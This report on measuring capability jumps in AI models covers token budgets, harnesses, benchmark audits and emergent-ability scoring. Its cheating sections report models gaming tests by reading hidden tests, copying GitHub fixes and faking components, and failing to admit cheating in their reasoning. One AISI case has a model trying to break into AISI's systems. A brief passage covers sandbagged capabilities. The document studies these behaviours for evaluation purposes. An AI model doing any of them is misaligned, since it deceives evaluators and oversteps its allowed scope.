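| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
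| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming tests are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while newer ones generally kept improving, so a larger budget widened the gap between older and newer models.

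**Number of attempts.** If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, it will solve about 83% of tasks at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵), so an old model's score from one attempt is not comparable with a new model's best of five. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the same total budget into ten separate attempts, and counting a question as solved if any attempt was right, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added only 3 points on FrontierMath. Newer models tended to gain less from extra attempts, so splitting the budget this way would narrow the gap between generations. Letting models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam added 9 points without feedback and 25 points when the evaluators told them whether an answer was right.

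Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model already has or teach it a new one, and the two are hard to tell apart. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for the distinction. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a more practical test. The evaluator trains a model while updating only a small random share of its parameters, then does the same with similar models that should lack the behaviour. If the first model learns the behaviour much more easily than the others, the behaviour was probably already there.

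One failed attempt at fine-tuning proves little. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes attempts to recover abilities that models had been told to hide, in which full fine-tuning on a handful of examples gave widely different results from run to run. Fine-tuning can also make a model's performance depend on the harness used in training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on transcripts from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another.

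### Splitting a gain into two parts

To isolate the model's contribution, evaluators need four scores:

| | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | a | b |
| New model | c | d |

If a developer tests the old model in the old setup and the new model in the new one, the headline gain is d − a. The model's contribution is c − a in the old setup and d − b in the new one. Averaging the two gives

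model part = [(c − a) + (d − b)] / 2

setup part = [(b − a) + (d − c)] / 2,

which add up to d − a. If c − a and d − b are very different, the average hides something important, and evaluators should report both.

For several tests, Anthropic published scores for both Claude Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6, with and without tools. One was ScreenSpot-Pro, which asks a model to find small buttons and menus in screenshots of professional software. Without tools, Opus 4.6 scored 57.7% and Mythos Preview 79.5%. With Python tools for analysing images, they scored 83.1% and 92.8%. Comparing Opus 4.6 without tools to Mythos Preview with them would give a jump of 35.1 points. Changing the model added 21.8 points without tools and 9.7 with them, an average of 15.8. The other 19.3 points, more than half of the jump, would have come from the tools.

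The new model's advantage barely depended on the tools. Its gain in percentage points was much smaller with them, mostly because both scores were closer to 100%. On the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), the gain was 1.04 without tools and 0.96 with them. The pattern was the same on FigQA, a test on figures from biology papers, where the gains were 1.02 and 0.99.

Using the same setup for both models can still favor one of them. For these tests, Anthropic also began leaving each model's reasoning in the text it sent to the grader. This made almost no difference except on CharXiv, a test on scientific charts, where it noticeably lowered Opus 4.6's score. The grading change may therefore explain part of the new model's 25-point lead on CharXiv without tools.

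Evaluators can extend the same method to more than two models or harnesses. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into a model effect, a harness effect, the interaction between them, and the differences between repeated runs. Without repeated runs, evaluators may mistake chance variation for an interaction.

### Anthropic's kernel task

In another of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip. Anthropic reports the best speedup each model achieved:

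| | Standard harness | Experimental harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190 times | 427 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399 times | Not reported |

Speedups are multiples, so it makes sense to compare ratios. In the standard harness, the new model's speedup was 2.1 times the old model's. Moving the old model to the experimental harness multiplied its speedup by 2.2, slightly more than the gain from switching models.

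The missing fourth result, for Mythos Preview in the experimental harness, would show whether the gains from the new model and the better harness combine. If Mythos Preview reached about 900 times, its advantage over Opus 4.6 would be proportionally the same in both harnesses. If it reached only about 430, Opus 4.6 would have caught up when both models used the better harness. The published figures could be used to claim that ability doubled (190 to 399) or that it did not improve (427 to 399), but in the second comparison only the old model had the better harness.

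The harness also affects whether a result looks new. Anthropic treats a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. In the standard harness, Mythos Preview passed that threshold and Opus 4.6 did not, but Opus 4.6 had already passed it in the experimental harness.

Chance may also have played a large part, because each figure is a best result rather than an average. The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 reached 252 times in the standard harness, well above its successor. Mythos Preview's result is only 1.6 times as high as that of Opus 4.5.

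Anthropic also found that its test software had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text they can take into account at once), even when they could handle a million. It re-ran Opus 4.6 and reported the updated scores. If it had corrected the limit only for the new model, any resulting difference in scores would have looked like progress.

### Longer time limits on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic also suspected that the time limits in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were hiding real ability. It reran the test with four-hour limits, about four times the usual, and corrected some faulty tasks. Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1%, and GPT-5.4's from 68.3% to 75.3%. OpenAI had separately reported 75.1% for GPT-5.4, using a specialised harness.

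| Comparison | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own scores, version 2.0 | 82.0% | 75.1% | 6.9 |
| Anthropic's runs, usual limits | 82.0% | 68.3% | 13.7 |
| Anthropic's runs, longer limits and corrected tasks | 92.1% | 75.3% | 16.8 |

Mythos Preview leads in all three comparisons, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Anthropic ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness and its own model in a different harness, Terminus-2, so the gap partly reflects the harnesses. Mythos Preview's score rose 3 points more than GPT-5.4's in the re-run, a difference too small to tell us much with only 89 tasks. Anthropic also changed the time limits and the tasks together, so the results don't show how much the extra time helped.

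Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% under the usual time limits, so the jump between Anthropic's models was about 17 points. Anthropic did not report a score for Opus 4.6 with the longer limits. Comparing its 65.4% with the new model's 92.1% under the longer limits would inflate the jump to about 27 points. Even the usual time limits can favor one model, because a model on slower servers completes fewer steps in the same time.

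### Jumps that weak elicitation hides

If evaluators elicit both models weakly, they can miss a real jump until someone finds a better setup.

AISI's hacking tests show how much a larger token budget can raise a model's measured capability. AISI estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that this length doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, switching to the larger budget would have added about 13 months of apparent progress to its chart without any new model.

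Using the same budget for every model avoids that mistake, but the choice of budget still affects the trend. Over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. An evaluator who used only the small budget could have missed an acceleration. It is best to plot each model's score against its budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

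Larger budgets don't always help. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, its time horizon on software tasks barely changed.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a developer who makes too little effort to draw out a model's abilities in testing may release it without enough safeguards, and learn what it can fully do only when someone discovers a new technique. The paper aims for about as much effort as a motivated attacker would make, but leaves open how much is enough, since a score can always be improved further. The highest score anyone can reach may matter most for a safety decision, but measuring a jump requires putting the same effort into the old model as the new one, even if nobody plans to use the old one again.

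### What an outside tester needs

To repeat a developer's test, outsiders need nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum says this is often difficult, partly because the details may be commercially sensitive. The Canadian government's guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED Canada) recommends that evaluators publish enough detail, where feasible, for others to replicate a test. For a model that uses tools, these details should include the harness version, the token and time limits, the number of attempts and any feedback the model receives.

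Developers can attach conditions to outside testers' access. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which was too wide to confirm or rule out even a doubling.

The computing cost can be modest. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 for each combination of model and setup, or $14,000 for all four. Liu and Han calculate that an evaluator using 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five, while one using 45 tasks would miss a 12-point difference about half the time.

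A failed replication may show only that the outside tester's setup was broken. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% when minimally connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when fully connected. METR's scoring code at first rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Epoch AI advises using the developer's servers as a reference, since other hosts often serve new models badly. Even that may not be enough. Anthropic struggled to reproduce Gemini 3.1 Pro's best results on Terminal-Bench, although two months earlier its tests had matched Google's published score.

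Outside testers also got much lower scores than the developers announced for Reflection 70B, an open model from 2024, and for OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath. A low score alone cannot show whether the developer was dishonest, used a different setup or tested a different version.

Testers can guard against their own errors by first running a model whose score is well established. Before grading Mythos Preview on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Anthropic tried its method on Opus 4.6 and got 42.3%, compared with MathArena's 47.0%. That 4.7-point difference is small compared with the lead of Mythos Preview, which scored 97.6%, more than 50 points higher. If a tester can't reproduce the old model's score either, failing to reproduce the new model's score is only weak evidence against it. If the old model's score matches and the new one's falls far short over several hundred tasks, with the published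 settings and no technical errors in the transcripts, the developer needs to explain the shortfall.

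## Auditing the tasks, the graders and the transcripts

Running two models under the same conditions does not correct for a faulty grader, because the same grader marks both. Even when nothing has leaked, a score can be too low because the tests reject correct work, or too high because they accept incomplete work or leave a loophole that lets a model pass without doing the task. To find these errors, evaluators have to examine the tasks, the solutions and the transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a run.

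### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives the model a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, but not the tests. The model's fix must pass every test, including some that fail on the old code and others that check that the rest of the software still works. But the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, so another correct fix may fail them.

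OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the 500 that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws.

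In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests required a detail that the description did not mention. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", the name used in the original fix, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the description did not ask for. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmers had fixed three bugs and the tests checked all three.

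The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%. If those 82 could not be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The record was already 81%, so even a very large improvement in capability could have added only about 3 points.

This way of choosing tasks was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept incomplete work. A lenient test makes a task easier to pass, so o3 would probably have passed that task consistently and OpenAI would have left it out of the audit.

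OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because of these flaws and the memorisation it had found with its contamination probe.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, 731 of which are public. The best score on these rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too.

In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first compared the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed those tasks. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. The first group judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the second 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about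 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

The two groups agreed fairly well about what was wrong, with the engineers' judgments overlapping the fault categories from the AI-assisted review in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. The reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so their agreement is not evidence about faults the filter missed.

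Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticizes OpenAI for publishing its conclusions from both audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Other people cannot recalculate scores excluding the broken tasks without those verdicts. OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks, which is another reason to want an independent audit.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) describes how a team from Reflection AI and Scale AI, which maintains the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the faults that had been flagged. When they changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task had to solve it from the new instructions alone.

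The 66% is higher than OpenAI's 30% partly because it includes minor repairs. In 223 tasks, the team changed only the grading files, often so that the grader would run just the relevant tests. The team removed 89 tasks (12%). In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests enforced a requirement missing from the instructions.

### How a model can pass 80% of a test that is 30% broken

OpenAI estimates that only about 512 of the tasks, or 70%, are sound. If all the broken tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so the model must have passed at least 75 broken tasks.

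Some broken tasks are too easy rather than impossible. The engineers counted about 69 tasks with tests that checked too little, nearly enough to account for the 75. A model can also pass an unfairly strict test by happening to choose the original programmers' function name, or by remembering it. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-bench Pro score.

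Models can also look up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that one leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 make up 16% of the benchmark. A few of those may have failed by chance, but chance alone should turn about as many failures into passes as passes into failures. In a similar experiment by another group, 186 of a model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

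Even so, broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise in scores. In the worst case, the older model passed none of the broken tasks and the newer one passed all of them. All 170 of the older model's passes would then be on the 512 sound tasks, a score of 33%, and the newer model would have passed 368 of them, or 72%. The rise would still be 39 points, although memorised or copied solutions could have inflated it.

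Faulty tasks also hid real ability. In one group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any model tested before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15. On the 642 tasks that remain in the new version, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% with internet access blocked. Memorisation is still possible, because the original fixes are older than the models. Some repaired instructions also give more detail than before, which may make those tasks easier.

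### Passes that hide incomplete work

To find lenient tests, auditors have to examine solutions that passed. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this for five programming benchmarks. An AI agent splits a task's instructions into separate requirements, looks for any that a model's passing solution may violate, and writes a new test for each suspected violation. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the model's solution fails. A second AI agent then rejects tests that require anything the instructions do not.

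One task asked for a way to replace selected items in a list, including in reverse order. A solution passed all the official tests but failed when the replacement items came from the same list, a case the tests did not include.

Of 4,487 passes, 34.4% violated at least one requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 80.5% to 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 51.4% to 36.4% on SWE-bench Pro. The problem was worse on DeepSWE, where 43.5% of passes failed the new tests, even though its makers had written their own tests to avoid this weakness.

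These standards are strict because one overlooked special case counts as much as a missing feature. The results also depend on how the AI reviewers interpret ambiguous instructions. A cheaper version of the method reuses each new test on other solutions to the same task. It rejected 1,863 passes on three of the benchmarks, but the full version confirmed only 49% of those rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague instructions.

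If lenient tests affect both models alike, they inflate the jump less than they inflate a score. If 29% of each model's passes were invalid, a measured jump from 30% to 60% would really be a jump from 21% to 43%. The jump shrinks further if the new model leaves more work unfinished than the old one, so evaluators have to audit both models' passes.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can distort a result far more than faulty tasks do. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some tasks the model got hold of information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

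| Cheated attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and shorter than Claude Mythos Preview's, so there was no jump. Counting the cheated attempts as successes made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at least 24 times as long.

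How evaluators count cheated passes can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks. It solves 4 honestly, fails 6 honestly and passes the other 10 by cheating. Its success rate is 20% if the cheated passes count as failures (4 of 20), 40% if evaluators leave them out (4 of 10) and 70% if they count as successes (14 of 20).

METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the 270-hour estimate is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR still believed the model was not much more capable than the best existing ones. The trend is a reasonable starting assumption, but it cannot show whether this model departed from it.

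### How reviewers find cheating

A passing score alone doesn't show whether a model cheated. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should therefore study transcripts systematically.

Large evaluations produce too many transcripts for people to read them all. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes using language models for a first pass. Three models read each transcript along with the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts cases where the average is at least 5.

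Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, report that models passed by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a hacking test, and in at least 4.8% on another, where they crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Even a low average can distort a comparison if the cheating is concentrated in the newest models. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved three Cybench tasks by finding the answer online, o3 had solved one, and the nine other models had solved none this way.

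AI reviewers make mistakes too. METR (2025) tested them on transcripts that people had already labelled. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the best reviewers caught 80% to 90% of the runs with the behaviour they were looking for. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a reviewer catches 85% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag about 43 cheating runs and 48 honest ones. People then read 91 transcripts instead of 1,000, but they don't see the 7 cheating runs that the reviewer missed.

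The real miss rate may be higher. METR found its examples of cheating through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated screening, which were less likely to catch subtle cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* likewise treats its figures as lower bounds. AISI tested its AI reviewer on cases that people had identified, and people also check the transcripts behind its published results.

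Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat. The models did not consistently admit it, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often left it out of their written reasoning. In METR's tests, however, access to that reasoning made little difference to detecting this kind of cheating, because the evidence was usually in the code.

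Some cheating is easier to catch by grading the work again on a clean machine. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that several models had faked a missing software component outside the code they submitted, so their solutions passed on the machine where the model worked but failed on a clean one. Neither method can detect a memorised solution, which may look just like skilled work.

A drop in detected cheating is therefore hard to interpret. METR warns that if future models show much less visible misbehaviour, they may have learned to hide it.

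### How to score a cheated pass

The argument for counting a cheated pass as a failure is that it provides no evidence of the skill being tested. But a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. In the GitHub experiment, 237 of the 351 passes with copied solutions held up when the model could no longer reach GitHub. Counting all 351 as failures would have been wrong for about two-thirds of them, and counting them all as successes would have been wrong for the rest.

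Leaving out the cheated attempts can also inflate a model's score. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it cannot do, the remaining tasks will be easier for it.

The best solution is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks with both models. If that is impossible, evaluators can count detected cheating as failure for the new model and as success for the old one. A jump that remains cannot come from how they scored that cheating. If the jump disappears, they should try the opposite scoring before dismissing it, since the first may have hidden a real gain.

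Cheating may also reveal an ability that the test was not designed to measure. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a setup error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against weaker security. A score of zero is correct for that task, but it doesn't reflect the model's hacking skills or its willingness to break rules, so evaluators should report such attempts separately.

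What counts as cheating can depend on the evaluator. AISI uses the term for actions that break a task's rules or go beyond its scope. Hamin and Edelman apply it to any solution that exploits a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how it works. A programmer who finds a published fix online has done nothing wrong, and a company may want a model that does the same. But a model that passed a test by finding published fixes may do much worse on a bug that nobody has fixed.

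## Replacing pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones

Pass-or-fail scoring can make steady progress look sudden, even if the tasks are sound and every pass is legitimate. To check for this, evaluators can rescore the same outputs on a continuous scale, which gives credit for getting closer to a pass, and see whether the jump remains.

### How a threshold makes a jump

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model passes only if it gets every step right. If errors are independent and the model gets each step right with probability r, the pass rate is r⁵⁰.

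| Reliability per step | Average errors in 50 steps | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 97.5% | 1.25 | 28% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

When a model's reliability per step rises from 95% to 99%, the share of tasks it passes rises from 8% to 61%. The jump seems to disappear when measured in reliability per step, because this gain of 4 points is smaller than the earlier gain from 90% to 95%. Measured by error rate, however, the later gain is larger, since it cut errors to a fifth while the earlier one halved them. Evaluators therefore still have to choose a scale. For chained steps, the error rate is the better choice because it determines how many steps a model typically completes before it fails.

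They can then extend the earlier trend. Suppose three successive models made errors on 10%, 5% and 2.5% of steps. If the error rate halved again, the next model would have a pass rate of 53%, so an actual pass rate of 60% would be close to the trend. A pass rate of 90% would require an error rate of about 0.2%, a sixth of what the trend predicts. In that case, rescoring would confirm the jump.

Real errors are not always independent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how AI agents' success declined as tasks got longer, in 36 combinations of model and task type. A constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, success tended to drop abruptly, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failing in a way that their reliability on short tasks would not have predicted.

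### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many sudden gains come from the scoring rule. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

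Wei and colleagues recognised that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the correct answer rose with model size, even though their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is not a long chain of steps.

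Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) by giving four GPT-3 models problems in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance rose suddenly with model size when they required every digit of a four- or five-digit answer to be correct, but smoothly when they scored the same outputs by how many changes would correct the answer.

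Testing on more problems also showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. A small test can easily miss this. For example, a model that gets each of five digits right 30% of the time answers 0.24% of problems correctly, so it will most likely score zero on 100 problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on these tests appeared under two of its 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple choice marked right or wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems if most of the tests use those two metrics anyway. They also checked more directly by rescoring Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tests where performance had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

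The researchers also created apparent jumps deliberately. Image models that improved smoothly seemed to gain an ability suddenly when an image counted as correctly reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cut-off. The researchers concluded that some reported jumps were artifacts, but did not claim that all were.

The Brier score can also mislead, as Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that assigns 25% to every option scores 0.75. The second model is no better at identifying the right answer, so a smooth improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 would reflect only better-calibrated guessing.

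Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters and compared them by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2. For MMLU and a similar Chinese test, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer had the same threshold, so the scoring rule alone could not explain it. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping. The 2.2 threshold depends on the training data and on how the developer splits text into tokens.

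Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagreed with both sides. They trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points, then tested them on adding numbers longer than any in their training data. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, even on a continuous measure of error. But the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

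A jump can therefore be real for one model even if the chance of learning a skill changes smoothly with model size. Suppose that chance is 30% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 70% for a large one. A developer who trains one of each has about a 1 in 4 chance of seeing two failures followed by a success, which would look like a threshold at the largest size.

Zhao and colleagues also found two groups of MMLU scores when they partly retrained a small Qwen model 80 times. That result is less informative about knowledge, because the models in the lower-scoring group had failed to learn the multiple-choice format.

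More recent work has found sudden changes within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of Pythia language models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. The jump happened at different times in different runs, but earlier on average in larger models.

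The sudden rise coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words affect a model's next word. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the change, that version gained most of the ability. This is good evidence of an abrupt internal change, but the main experiments used single prompts, and a benchmark that averages many such changes could still improve smoothly.

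As of November 2026, the debate was not settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. It is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers a claim of emergence stronger if the jump survives changes of metric, prompt and data subset, and if researchers can identify the mechanism behind it. Most of the evidence for sudden changes comes from models far smaller than today's leading ones, because the leading models cost too much to train hundreds of times.

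### Continuous scores and their faults

Partial credit is the simplest alternative to pass-or-fail scoring, but it can reward worthless work. If 18 of a programming task's 20 tests check that old features still work, a model that changes nothing scores 90%. The unit of credit can also be arbitrary. If the correct answer to a sum is 5,000, counting correct digits gives 9,000 a higher score than 4,999, even though 4,999 is much closer.

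The probability a model assigns to the right answer can reveal progress before the model gets any questions right. However, it can rise from 1% to 20% while the model still gives a wrong answer a higher probability. Providers of many commercial models do not release these probabilities, and the method does not suit tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing a program. A leaked answer would also raise the probability, so this score cannot rule out contamination.

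Evaluators can instead run each task many times and report the share of successful attempts. This separates a model that never succeeds from one that occasionally does, but rare successes take many attempts to find. A model with a 0.5% success rate has a 37% chance of failing 200 attempts in a row.

The average also doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. A success rate of 50% could mean that a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves every task half the time. Trying again would help only in the second case. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when one model attempted one of METR's tasks repeatedly, all the attempts had the same result 83% of the time. If attempts were independent, METR's type of statistical model would predict about 60%. Repeating the same tasks therefore adds less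 information than the number of attempts suggests.

### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For each model, it fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the time a task takes a skilled person. The parameter h is the time horizon, because a task of length h gives a success rate of exactly 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. A program chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results. The task length at which the model succeeds with any other probability p is

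h (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

With h at 4 hours and β at 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. With the same h and β at 0.5, it reaches 80% only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. Two models with the same time horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

For tasks that chain many steps together, a suitable continuous score is the model's horizon, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing. At 95% reliability per step, the horizon is about 14 steps, and at 99% it is 69. This improvement raised the pass rate on 50-step tasks from 8% to 61%, but it made the horizon five times as long, in line with the fall in errors from 5% to 1% per step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same reasoning to argue that small gains in accuracy on short tasks can greatly extend the length of task a model can complete.

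The time horizon still depends on pass-or-fail scores. When a task has a continuous score, METR converts it to a pass or fail using a threshold that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. A modest improvement could therefore turn most failures into passes. This may have contributed to the sharp rise in Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on those tasks, and the continuous scores would show whether it did.

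Equal proportional increases in time horizon also may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

In March 2026, METR examined how much its estimates depended on the method:

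| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Fitting error, since corrected | Correction lowered it by up to 20% |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Errors in the human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |

The fitting error came from an extra term that made the curves too shallow. It tended to lower the estimated time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated progress.

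The standard curve is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If a model fails a few tasks where the curve predicts near-certain success, the fitted curve becomes shallower and reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

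METR has few long tasks with which to correct such errors. Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, but its estimated success rate falls so slowly with task length that it would not reach 20% until tasks took about 120 hours. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Some models' estimates also change considerably without the public tasks, or with a different rule for scoring cheating.

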